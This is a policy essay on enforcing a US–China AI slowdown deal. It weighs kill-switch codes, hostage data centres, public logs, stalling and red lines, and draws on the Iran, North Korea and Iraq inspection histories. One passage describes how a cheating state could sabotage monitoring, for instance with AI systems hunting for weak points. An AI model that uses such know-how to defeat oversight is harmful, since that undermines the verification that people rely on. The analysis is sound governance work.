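Russia and China maintain that snapback was invalid and that the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). According to a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), the process had to start with the deal's own dispute procedure. Iran also says that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and had no right to complain, according to *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC* in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times. In 2020, the Europeans likewise denied that Washington had any right to use snapback.

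The sanctions came back without a new decision, but the bodies that monitor them need several decisions to operate. Council members have to agree on a chair for the sanctions committee, and they had not done so by mid-September 2026, so the committee could not work. Diplomats told The National that Russia and China had also rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts that investigates violations. On 17 September the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Russia's ambassador called the committee "illegitimate", according to the Iranian agency Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*. Britain insisted that the sanctions still bound every UN member.

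The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor Iran's nuclear sites, has had little more success. Its board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, the first such referral in 20 years and a day before the Western push described in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026). The inspectors had left Iran after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. On 27 October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that they were working only at the Bushehr power plant and could not verify the 440 kilograms, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (Anews, 2026).

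### Did snapback work?

Snapback worked as intended inside the Council, where Russia and China, both permanent members, opposed the sanctions but couldn't block them. The European Union and Britain quickly restored their own measures and could point to a UN obligation. But snapback couldn't make Russia and China enforce sanctions they didn't recognise, and it didn't bring Iran back into compliance. There was also little left to threaten Iran with, because American sanctions had already cut it off from much of world trade and China was buying most of its oil anyway.

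It is harder to judge whether the threat restrained Iran in earlier years. Iran kept to the limits while the United States was in the deal and broke them after Washington removed most of the benefits. This suggests the benefits mattered more than the threat.

Snapback was also all or nothing. The Europeans had no smaller penalty to use when Iran first slightly exceeded a limit, so they held back for years. Then they had to either use snapback before it expired or lose the option. Iran and the inspectors reached a new agreement on access during the 30-day period, but the sanctions returned anyway.

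A slowdown agreement between the United States and China would have no UN sanctions to restore, because the Security Council has never imposed any on either country. Instead, Washington could suspend some of its chip controls, and Beijing its rare-earth controls, for 90 days at a time. Each suspension would lapse unless inspectors confirmed that the other side was complying. Neither government would need a UN committee to enforce its penalty, and both would have something to lose, whereas snapback protected only one side of the Iran deal. But either president could still renew a suspension that should lapse, or find a pretext to let one lapse.

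### Data centres as hostages

Plan A's MACD applies only to data centres that countries build after the deal. It is supposed to remove the compute overhang if the deal collapses, so the race would restart roughly where it stopped.

Daniel Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours two ways to build the penalty into the agreement. In one, new chips would run only while they kept receiving a coded "continue" message from the rival country. China could shut down new American chips by no longer sending the message, and the United States could do the same to new Chinese chips.

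Politicians may reasonably suspect that someone could hack such a system, so Plan A adds a cruder method. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its new ones in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country could send troops to seize the other's sites, and Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy the chips before the troops captured them. He thinks this is much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres in Virginia. A site further from the rival would be riskier, because its owner might fight for it or the rival might decide that seizing it wasn't worth the effort.

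Each country would also keep some compute in "cold storage", a reserve that the other could not destroy. The reserves would reflect what countries had before the deal, and could also hold specialised chips that run only relatively safe models. Forethought gives these shares of the world's compute:

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2040 under Plan A | 35% | 20% | 45% |
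| After destruction, with only cold storage left | 80% | 8% | 12% |

Destruction would raise the American advantage over China from less than 2:1 to 10:1. Based on Forethought's growth figures, destruction in 2040 would also eliminate about 99.99% of all compute if the reserves held only as much as the world had before the deal.

The reserves would at least limit what a covert project could gain from a collapse. If China had hidden chips equal to 0.5% of the world's compute before the deal, they would add only about a sixteenth to its reserve. A project that had kept diverting new chips throughout the slowdown would be a much bigger problem.

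### Could a government detect and destroy in time?

Forethought doubts that inspectors would notice a violation quickly enough. If they took several days, a fast intelligence explosion might already be over. Even if they noticed halfway through, the cheating state could copy its models and new algorithms to a safe place, let the rival destroy the data centres, and rebuild with a large head start. It would probably have sabotaged the monitoring equipment beforehand, perhaps with the help of millions of expert-level AI systems searching for weak points. Forethought suggests building safeguards into AI systems everywhere to prevent them from doing such searches, but engineers have to look for the same weak points to strengthen the equipment.

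Kokotajlo would have data centres that do AI research publish logs of their activity as it happened, so that rival companies, foreign governments and independent scientists could all check them. Monthly audits would give a cheat a month to work undetected between visits, and a few government inspectors might not recognise dangerous research if it was described as safety work. Public logs are a good answer to a company that breaks the rules in plain view, but they are weaker against a government that has learned to fake them, because the thousands of people checking would be reading false records.

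The rival would also have to destroy the data centres quickly. Forethought imagines the cheat secretly disabling the chips' shutdown mechanism and flying in troops to defend its sites. It proposes that no country be allowed to keep forces in or near the country that hosts its data centres. Plan A's codes and locations would back each other up, since a cheat that broke the codes would still have to defend a site on its rival's border.

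The arrangement becomes more complicated once a third power catches up. If Europe had enough compute for an intelligence explosion, it might put some data centres where the United States could destroy them and others where China could. The United States would then depend on China to destroy part of Europe's compute, and China and Europe could together start an intelligence explosion that the United States couldn't stop.

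### Would a government choose to destroy?

Forethought is most worried about this question. Under nuclear deterrence, a government holds back its missiles because it expects the other side to retaliate. The same reasoning would discourage China from destroying American data centres after an American breach, because it would expect to lose its own, whereas both countries would keep theirs if it did nothing.

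Destroying the data centres might not be enough either, because the cheat could rebuild them quickly if it still had its chip factories and robots. Plan A would therefore put those in zones that the rival could destroy as well. By that stage, the factories and robots could make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia persuaded Washington to relax export controls, and expects companies to lobby far harder against destroying everything they own.

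Suppose destruction would cost a government D, while a disaster caused by the rival's breakout would cost it L. If destruction would lower the chance of that disaster by r, the government should choose it only if

r × L > D

If losing the data centres would be a tenth as bad as the disaster, destroying them is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of disaster by more than 10 percentage points. If AI ran so much of the economy that losing the data centres would be half as bad, the threshold would be 50 points. A government would therefore need more evidence of danger as compute accumulated, while a breakout would leave it less and less time to collect that evidence.

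China has another reason to hesitate in Forethought's example. The United States would already be ahead and could save its models and algorithms, while the destruction would leave China with a much smaller share of the world's compute. China would go ahead only if its leaders were convinced that a fast intelligence explosion was unacceptably dangerous. Its leadership could also change, and a few days of indecision could be fatal.

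Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge, and says they should be, because governments would threaten to destroy compute over tariffs if doing so cost little. He wants them to settle most disputes by ordinary diplomacy and to destroy compute only when they fear something worse. In the interview he adds that other countries would also act if they expected the United States to use superintelligence to conquer the world, so the threat doesn't depend only on fear of losing control of AI.

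Kokotajlo concedes that a bluff could fail. A new American president might support companies that claimed to have found a safe way to build superintelligence. Other countries might think the claim was probably true, decide not to wreck their economies over the remaining risk, and let the United States go ahead. Kokotajlo thinks the world would still be better off than if there had been no deal, because it would have had several extra years to study the problem.

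That reply is persuasive if governments judge the danger correctly, but Kokotajlo's biggest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. The reply also assumes that the deal hasn't made the final race more dangerous. If the added compute survives because everyone is afraid to destroy it, the world could face a much faster intelligence explosion than it would have without the deal, and a few extra years of research may not make up for that.

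### Rules, hosts and the temptation to strike first

*AI 2040: is it actually a deal* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would watch and destroy each other's compute, but not how they would decide together what to allow. In the plan's story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on systems that keep learning after release, and American regulators think this is too dangerous. The president telephones Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critique argues that countries sign agreements to limit this kind of bargaining, and would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle disputes.

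A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose, and that transparency plus MACD would be an improvement even without any. The team would welcome a better procedure. One is hard to design because a vote between two countries can tie, and neither would want a third country to break it. A rule about what happens during a dispute might be easier to accept. For example, either government could impose a 60-day halt on a disputed activity while experts examined it, up to a fixed number of times a year. The halt wouldn't settle who was right, but it would give the two leaders an option to try before using the destruct codes.

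Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with interests of their own. He expects host countries, chipmakers and equipment suppliers to bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees and access to technology. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could take their place, and that many would want to. Mongolia has no AI industry, and as a host it could demand payment, part ownership or the right to see what the data centres were doing. It would also gain the power to shut them down, which Kokotajlo sees as an attraction for Mongolia. But he admits that negotiations over who may destroy what could fail. Another problem is that Mongolia lies between China and Russia, so every American chip would have to pass through or over one of them.

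The critic also fears that a government would use MACD for something unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on advanced chips than America's, Beijing might join the deal and then trigger the destruction to gain an advantage. An unstable president might trigger it on impulse. Forethought's figures suggest that Washington could be tempted too, since destruction would restore its old 10 to 1 compute advantage over China.

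In one respect, though, MACD should be more stable than nuclear deterrence. A country that launches nuclear missiles first may hope to destroy the missiles that would hit back, but destroying a rival's data centres doesn't prevent the rival from withholding its codes. Striking first would protect the attacker only if the victim needed its data centres to organise a response, or if the attacker had already disabled the codes in its own chips.

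### Milder designs

A penalty that is smaller or easier to reverse may deter more, because governments are more likely to use it. Limiting the growth of compute is one way to make the penalty smaller, since there would be less to destroy. If the world's compute doubled every year for three years instead of growing fivefold each year, it would grow eightfold instead of about a hundredfold. By the AI Futures Project's estimate of how compute affects speed, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year before those three years of growth would take about 12 weeks after the slower growth, compared with two weeks after the faster growth. The extra time would let inspectors notice it and leaders respond.

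Forethought leans towards freezing construction altogether. It suggests favouring algorithms that work only with a lot of compute and run badly on hardware outside the legitimate projects, so that better software doesn't help covert ones. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with a version of Plan A along these lines. He still leans towards building more compute, partly because safer methods may use compute less efficiently. If an AI system that reasons in readable text needs ten times the compute of one that doesn't, a world with plenty of chips can easily run it.

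Governments can also deliver the benefits of an agreement in stages. The Iran deal began this way. According to *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, the UN sanctions ended only after the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps. In a slowdown, the United States could license chips or rented compute every three months, provided the other state's latest chip register is accurate.

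In the earlier payoff game, a government with a discount factor of 0.9 would comply only if it expected its rival to discover cheating within about 10 periods. If it also received a benefit worth 1 in every period until it was caught, it would comply even if it expected discovery to take 13 periods. A single benefit at the start would not have this effect, because a government that cheated would still keep it. Staged benefits help less against a decisive breakout. If winning the race is worth 10, the chance of catching a cheat in time must be at least 78% without the benefits and 70% with them.

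An agreement could also suspend benefits automatically when a country refused an inspection or was 30 days late with its register. Both sides can easily tell when either has happened, whereas they may argue for months about whether a training run was dangerous. The benefits would resume once inspectors were let in. The rest of the agreement would stay in force, as it did under the naval escalator clause of 1936. Automatic suspension would work mainly against stalling and open obstruction, because a country that cheated carefully would submit false registers on time.

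The "continue" codes could also provide a milder penalty, if the chips stopped without being damaged. China could switch off some American chips for a week and then let them restart, a much easier decision than wrecking them. The two governments would have to choose how often the chips needed a new code. With a daily code, a cheat might have up to a day of computing left after its rival decided to stop it. An hourly code would reduce that to an hour at most, but any hour-long break in communications would shut down a large part of the economy.

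### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Forethought considers automating the penalty, because human leaders might hesitate to impose it. Governments would program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when the systems detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would deter states from cheating in the hope that a rival's leaders would not act.

An automatic system would also act on its mistakes. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Violations of an AI agreement would be harder to recognise than a missile launch. The critic of Plan A points out that nuclear powers have radar to detect incoming missiles, while governments would have to ask experts who often disagree whether an intelligence explosion had begun. *Superintelligence Deterrence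 Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) makes a similar criticism of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

To keep the chance of accidental destruction below 1% over ten years, the two countries' systems together could average no more than one false alarm in about 1,000 years. Nobody could confirm such a low error rate before relying on it. Even if the systems achieved it, and a real breakout happened once a century, about one alarm in eleven would be false. Automatic bombing would also contradict the understanding that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in November 2026, that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved.

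False alarms matter much less if the automatic step is easy to reverse. Suppose a suspicious reading triggered a three-day shutdown of a data centre while inspectors checked the site. A site with three false alarms a year would lose nine days, or about 2.5% of the year. Companies would complain, but a government could accept that loss in return for stopping a real breakout within hours. It would then have three days to decide whether to take any step it couldn't reverse.

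## How should a government answer a rival that stalls?

A state can defeat a slowdown by repeatedly delaying its own compliance. Its negotiators can ask for another round of talks, its legislature can postpone a vote, or its officials can ask for more time to count the country's chips. Any one delay could be innocent, because honest governments also run late. A government that loses patience may wreck a negotiation that was about to succeed, but if it keeps waiting, whichever country is still building AI gains the advantage.

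The United States and China might each believe that delay works in their favor. The United States has most of the world's compute, while Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders expect their position to improve. Each could stall and sincerely accuse the other of stalling. This hasn't happened yet in the US–China dialogue of 2026, because neither government has proposed slowdown terms that the other could stall on.

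### Where the delay happens

During negotiations, neither state owes the other anything, so a slow negotiator breaks no rule. The delay does little harm if both countries are still developing AI, but a lot if one has already stopped as a gesture of good faith.

Ratification can take years after leaders sign a treaty. The US Senate approved START II in 1996, three years after the presidents signed it. The Russian parliament took until 2000, partly because of anger over NATO's expansion and the bombing of Yugoslavia. A US president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so a long delay in Washington would be weak evidence of the president's intentions. China's legislature rarely defies the party leadership, so a long delay there would be more suspicious. Negotiators can reduce the problem by agreeing to apply parts of a treaty, such as its limits on training, from the day of signing.

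Stalling is most dangerous when a state is supposed to be carrying out an agreement, because it may already be enjoying the benefits. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and had 18 months to conclude an inspection agreement. It ratified one in April 1992, nearly five years late. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy, 1985-2022*, it had linked inspections to the removal of American nuclear weapons from South Korea. President Bush announced their withdrawal in September 1991, and North Korea signed the inspection agreement four months later, so its complaint probably had some substance. But during the delay, North Korea started up a reactor and began building a plant to separate plutonium, which can fuel a bomb.

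### How much does a missed milestone prove?

Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is stalling. A staller misses a milestone 80% of the time, and a sincere partner 40% of the time. These percentages are made up. After one miss, the chance that the rival is stalling is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67%

Each further miss doubles the odds, so the chance rises to 80% after two and 89% after three.

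The government has to wait to gain this confidence. The table assumes that the leading country has paused, that milestones fall every six months, and that the rival is the follower in Gan's main example.

| Milestones missed | Month | Chance of stalling | Catch-up time if the follower paused too | Catch-up time if it never paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 6 | 67% | 10.3 months | 6 months |
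| 2 | 12 | 80% | 8.6 months | None |
| 3 | 18 | 89% | 7.1 months | Already ahead |

A follower that never paused catches up with the leader before the leader is 85% sure that it is stalling. If the follower did pause, it misses its third milestone less than a month before Gan's agreement stops being workable. With milestones every two months, the leader would be equally confident by month 6.

A milestone that a sincere partner would miss only 10% of the time would help even more, because a single miss would raise the chance that the rival is stalling to 89%. Letting inspectors visit a site on short notice would make a good milestone, because an honest state could do it easily.

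Three misses can also be weaker evidence than they look. If one budget dispute caused all of them, they count for little more than one miss. A sincere partner may also miss milestones in protest if the accuser hasn't delivered what it promised. If protest raises a sincere partner's rate of missed milestones from 40% to 70%, one miss raises the chance that the partner is stalling only from 50% to 53%, and three raise it to 60%.

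Waiting for another milestone makes sense only if the result could change the decision. After two misses, the chance that the rival is stalling is 80%. A third miss would raise it to 89%, and a milestone met on time would lower it to 57%. A government that would act at anything above 50% would act either way, so it has no reason to wait.

### North Korea, 1992–2006

In May 1992 North Korea (DPRK) declared seven nuclear sites and about 90 grams of plutonium to the IAEA. The inspectors' analysis suggested that it had more plutonium, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). In February 1993 the inspectors demanded access to two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

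For the next year, North Korea let inspectors maintain their monitoring equipment but not carry out full inspections. In May 1994 it hastily unloaded its reactor in a way that prevented the inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had made earlier. The Clinton administration planned an air attack on the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. Then former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung offered to freeze the programme in return for talks.

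The two countries signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea would stop running its reactor and building two larger ones, and would eventually dismantle all three. In return, an international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), would build North Korea two reactors less suited to making bombs, with the first due in 2003. Until then, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year. The freeze held for eight years, with inspectors at Yongbyon to check it. Pollack (2003), in *The United States, North Korea, and the End*, notes that the two larger reactors North Korea had stopped building could have produced enough plutonium for more than 40 weapons a year.

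The American side was often late. Oil arrived irregularly for the first three years because KEDO lacked money, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Jones, 1999), an account given to Congress by its audit office. By the time of *Senate Hearing 105-652*, KEDO was $47 million in debt, and North Korea had responded to the late oil by starting maintenance work at its closed plutonium plant. KEDO didn't pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002, and the first reactor was unlikely to run before 2008.

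North Korea caused some of these delays itself. It fired a rocket over Japan in August 1998, and Japan responded by putting off signing an agreement to share the cost of the reactors. North Korea also blocked the permanent American diplomatic office that the 1994 agreement called for. It held 17 rounds of technical talks with the IAEA without progress on the main issues.

Even ordinary faults were hard to interpret. In early 1999 KEDO's oil meters failed for three months at the power plant that used the most fuel. North Korea reported unusually high consumption during the failure and normal consumption once the meters worked again. It blamed the increase on a shortage of hydropower and a leaking storage pit. Jones found no way to verify either explanation. The same year, American inspectors visited an underground site at Kumchang-ni that they suspected of nuclear work and found no evidence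 of it.

The agreement's wording made the dispute about inspections worse. North Korea had to satisfy the IAEA before it received the reactors' key nuclear components, which KEDO expected to deliver in mid-2005. The IAEA said its checks would take three to four years, so inspectors had to start by about mid-2002 to avoid delaying the reactors. But the agreement gave no starting date, so Washington could say North Korea was late while North Korea could say its obligation hadn't yet fallen due.

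In the summer of 2002 American intelligence concluded that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. American officials said North Korean diplomats admitted this in October, but North Korea denied that they had. KEDO stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and left the treaty.

*A Nuclear Dilemma*, in the Los Angeles Times, argues that North Korea never intended to let the IAEA find out what happened to its undeclared plutonium. The Arms Control Association's *Hinge Points* blames the United States for wrecking its nuclear deal with North Korea instead of working through the compliance problems. Pollack thinks both governments had lost interest in the deal and used the intelligence as a way out.

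Some of that intelligence was shaky. The Los Angeles Times' *An undone deal* describes how the chief American negotiator retreated in 2007 from earlier certainty about the uranium programme. But in 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a modern enrichment plant, so the suspicion was broadly right, even if Washington had overestimated how far the programme had got by 2002.

Ending the freeze was probably a mistake even if the intelligence was correct. The CIA thought the enrichment plant was at least three years from operating. North Korea already had enough spent reactor fuel for several bombs, and under the freeze it couldn't extract the plutonium without inspectors noticing. The United States ended the freeze to punish North Korea's enrichment work, and so gave up a working limit on plutonium, the faster route to a bomb.

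Six countries began talks on North Korea's nuclear programme in August 2003, with no freeze in place. The talks paused for about a year after the third round, partly because North Korea was waiting to see what President Bush's second administration would offer. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons, and the others agreed to discuss giving it a reactor "at an appropriate time". The next day it asked for the reactor as early as possible. That month the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Macau bank it accused of laundering North Korean money. North Korea boycotted the talks and tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) estimates that the country had no nuclear weapons in 2000 and enough material for four to six by 2008.

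### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to destroy the weapons under supervision. Sanctions on its oil would continue until it complied. Iraq declared only part of what it had. That summer it secretly destroyed most of the rest, leaving few records that could later prove it.

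Iraq also obstructed the inspectors. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots to keep them away from trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September guards trapped a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors had found documents about the nuclear weapons programme. Until 1995 Iraq denied having made biological weapons. It handed over hundreds of thousands of pages after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. He told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but they couldn't confirm this.

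Meanwhile, the inspections were working. By the mid-1990s inspectors had supervised the destruction of thousands of chemical munitions and were monitoring the factories that could have made more. But Iraq had less and less reason to cooperate. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that the sanctions should end if Iraq gave up its banned weapons. Iraq also complained that the United States was using the inspections to spy on it, and later reports showed that this was partly true. In December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days.

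Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after the Security Council gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. They carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but they did find missiles that slightly exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began destroying. On 7 March 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that he needed months to resolve the remaining questions, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

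The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that the country had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam had wanted Iran to think he might still have banned weapons, and he hoped to revive some programmes once sanctions ended. He therefore kept acting as if he were hiding weapons, though he had almost none left. Washington treated this as strong evidence that he had weapons, even though he might have acted in much the same way without any.

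American and British officials also gave too little weight to inspections that found nothing. Suppose a government is 90% sure that a country has hidden weapons, and that if the weapons exist, each tip it gives inspectors has a 10% chance of leading to them. After 30 tips fail to turn up weapons, the government should be only about 28% sure. It could reasonably lower its confidence by less if it thought the country was moving weapons before the inspectors arrived, but then it should say what result would change its mind.

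Better reasoning might not have prevented the Iraq war, because the Bush administration had other motives for removing Saddam. *Did North Korea Cheat* says it is now widely accepted that the administration distorted the intelligence.

A state in a slowdown could end up in Iraq's position if it secretly destroyed smuggled chips and then couldn't account for them. An agreement could extend Plan A's amnesty for missing chips to governments if they destroyed the chips in front of inspectors.

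### Stopping the clock during talks

An interim freeze removes most of the reward for stalling. In the payoff game from earlier, a state that races while its rival holds back gets 4 per period, compared with 3 under a finished agreement, so it gains by prolonging the talks. If both states freeze during the talks, it gets 3 whether or not the talks finish. However, a state that is content with the freeze has no reason to sign anything further.

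Freezes have worked even when talks went badly. In 1999 North Korea agreed not to test long-range missiles while it was talking to the United States. It kept to this until July 2006, years after the talks had lapsed. In late 2013 Iran agreed to limit its enrichment for six months, and other governments released some of Iran's frozen oil money in instalments. The limits stayed in force until the full nuclear deal in July 2015, even though the negotiators repeatedly missed their deadlines.

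For AI, both countries could stop their largest training runs for 90 days at a time, with inspectors present. They should also stop adding chips to their data centres, so that the response window doesn't shrink. The country that is behind might object that a freeze preserves the leader's advantage, but it would more easily accept a short freeze that lapses unless both sides renew it.

Governments can take some technical steps before they settle their political differences. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages, and warn that delay may make verification harder as hardware spreads and more companies learn to make advanced chips. Exchanging chip registers would be a good early step, because even a false register can be useful if it is specific. North Korea's 1992 nuclear declaration was specific enough for inspectors to discover that it was wrong.

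A government that doesn't want to reveal its data centres could first hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of its register, a short code computed from the full list. The code wouldn't show where the chips were, but the rival could later check the list against it to see whether the government had changed anything since talks began.

Meanwhile each government should do work that will be useful with or without an agreement, such as training inspectors, building monitoring equipment and continuing safety research. It should also make sure it can keep its own promises. KEDO had to raise money each year for the oil it supplied to North Korea, and governments didn't always provide enough. This gave North Korea a real grievance, which it could also use as an excuse. A government that offers chips or money in return for inspections should have its legislature approve them in advance.

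### When does a deadline help?

A dated milestone lets both sides see who is late. In February 2007, a six-country agreement gave North Korea 60 days to shut down its Yongbyon reactor and promised it 50,000 tons of oil in the same period. North Korea closed the reactor in July, about three months late, partly because of trouble releasing its money from a Macau bank, according to the Arms Control Association. Because the list of steps covered both sides, the other countries could see that the bank transfer was the obstacle, and they waited. Later, American officials thought North Korea had agreed orally to let inspectors take samples, but North Korea denied it, and the talks collapsed within months.

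An offer that expires can also discourage delay, but only if the rival believes it will disappear. Suppose the rival can sign now for a payoff of 3 per period, or race for one more period for a payoff of 1 and then sign for 3.5 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, it does better to wait unless it sees more than an 11% chance that the offer will vanish for good and leave both countries racing. A government that badly wants an agreement will struggle to convince its rival that the chance is even that high. It could more believably offer terms that gradually get worse, for example by reducing the compute the rival may keep for each month it delays.

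Deadlines do the most harm when a government has no modest response to a missed one. In late February 1993 the IAEA's board gave North Korea a fixed period to admit inspectors to the two waste sites, according to a United Nations account. Two weeks later North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the dispute widened from two sites to all of them. In 2003 the United States created its own deadline by sending an invasion force to the Gulf. It couldn't keep the troops ready indefinitely, and withdrawing them would have looked like a defeat, so it had little patience for the months Blix wanted.

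If a rival is late with its chip register during a slowdown, a modest response could be to suspend benefits automatically, as described earlier, and keep the freeze in place. If the rival needed another 60 days, it could get them by opening two sites of the other side's choice within 48 hours.

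## How can a government draw a red line that the rival believes?

A red line is an act or threshold that a government says will bring a specified response. A government can announce a red line without anyone's consent, so it can use one against a rival that refuses a slowdown, breaks it or stalls. A red line works only if the rival believes that the government will respond if the rival crosses the line, and won't otherwise.

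### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses a threat to keep a state from doing something, from compellence, which uses a threat to make it do something. Washington would be using deterrence if it warned Beijing not to start a training run above a certain size, and compellence if it told Beijing to shut down a run that had already begun.

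Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence. A government that wants to deter a rival can announce its line and wait, but a government that wants to compel one has to act first if the rival ignores it, and the rival may doubt that it will. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists other reasons. A state that gives in to a compellent threat may invite further demands, its leaders may feel humiliated, and people generally resist losing what they have. A state that obeys a deterrent threat can pretend it never planned to act.

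The two sides may disagree about whether a threat is meant to deter or to compel. In the 1950s, Washington described its threats to defend Taiwan as deterrence, but Beijing could see them as an attempt to make it accept a divided country. American officials might likewise think a cap on training runs preserves the status quo, while Chinese officials who expect to catch up would think it takes away their chance to do so.

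A government should announce its line before the rival reaches it. Companies in both countries have already passed the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP, so enforcing it would require compellence (making a rival stop what it is already doing) from the first day.

Schelling also argued that a threat needs a matching assurance, because a state has no reason to stop if it expects the same punishment either way. Suppose crossing the line would gain the rival G, and the response would cost it P. Let b be the chance of that response if it crosses the line, and a the chance that it suffers the same penalty even if it doesn't. The rival stays behind the line if

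G < (b − a) × P

In the earlier payoff game, a state gains 1 by racing while the other restrains. If crossing the red line brings an 80% chance of a penalty of 3, the expected penalty is 2.4, which is enough to deter the rival. But if the rival also sees a 50% chance of the same penalty when it complies, crossing adds only 0.9 to its expected loss, so it crosses. A harsher penalty would help, but no penalty is harsh enough if the rival considers it equally likely whether or not it crosses.

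Washington faces this problem. It tightened its chip controls three days before Trump met Xi in November 2026, so Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that new restrictions will come whatever their AI companies do.

### How often do compellent threats succeed?

Sechser collected 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which a state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened force if it didn't get one. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4%.

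| Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| All | 87 of 210 (41.4%) |
| With a show of force, such as mobilising troops | 81 of 162 (50.0%) |
| Without a show of force | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
| By a state that outspent its target on the military | 59 of 163 (36.2%) |
| By a state that spent less than its target | 28 of 47 (59.6%) |
| By a nuclear state against a non-nuclear one | 6 of 33 (18.2%) |

These simple comparisons don't adjust for other differences between the disputes. A government may mobilise troops mainly when it already intends to fight, and a weak state may threaten a stronger one only when it expects to win. Sechser has also suggested that targets stand firm against a powerful state because they worry about what it will demand next.

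The 41.4% figure is only a loose guide to AI. More than half the episodes involved territory, and major powers threatened each other in only 20 of the 242 pairs of states in the data. The data also cover threats of military force, while a government drawing a red line on AI could threaten to impose a trade penalty or to resume development to match its rival. No similar success rate exists for deterrence, since a state that was deterred may leave no sign that it ever considered acting.

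### Public commitments and money spent in advance

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) modelled two ways for a leader to show that a threat is serious. A leader can tie their own hands by making a commitment that would be embarrassing to break, or sink costs by spending money in advance.

Suppose a government would lose 2 points by imposing sanctions over a breach and 1 by ignoring it. The rival would expect the government to ignore it. If the president has publicly promised sanctions and would lose another 2 points by breaking the promise, ignoring the breach would mean losing 3, so sanctions become the better choice.

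A sunk cost, by contrast, is money the government cannot recover whatever it decides later. Spending 2 in advance on intelligence and monitoring is still informative, because a government that valued stopping the rival at only 1 would not have spent that much to prepare. Some preparations also reduce the harm a government would suffer from responding, as a stockpile of rare earths would if China retaliated against American sanctions.

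In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands with a public commitment. But this also creates a greater risk of war, because the commitment makes it harder for a leader to back down if the rival defies the threat.

The historical evidence for this theory is mixed. The success of threats with a show of force fits it, though mobilising troops both costs money and makes retreat more embarrassing. In Sechser's data, threats by democracies succeeded 40.0% of the time and those by other states 42.1%, which is no meaningful difference. Many scholars had expected democracies to make more believable threats, because voters can punish a leader who backs down. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford dissertation based on more than 124,000 archival documents, examines threats by US presidents since 1970 and questions the theories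 about both kinds of signal.

### China's warning in 1950

In the autumn of 1950 China made a serious threat that Washington didn't believe. North Korea had invaded the South in June, and by the end of September American-led forces had driven its army back to the 38th parallel, which had divided the two countries. President Truman had already authorised General Douglas MacArthur to continue north.

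On 30 September Premier Zhou Enlai said publicly that China would not stand by if imperialists invaded its neighbours. He didn't say what would count as an invasion or what China would do. Shortly after midnight on 3 October, he summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel, but not if only South Korean troops did.

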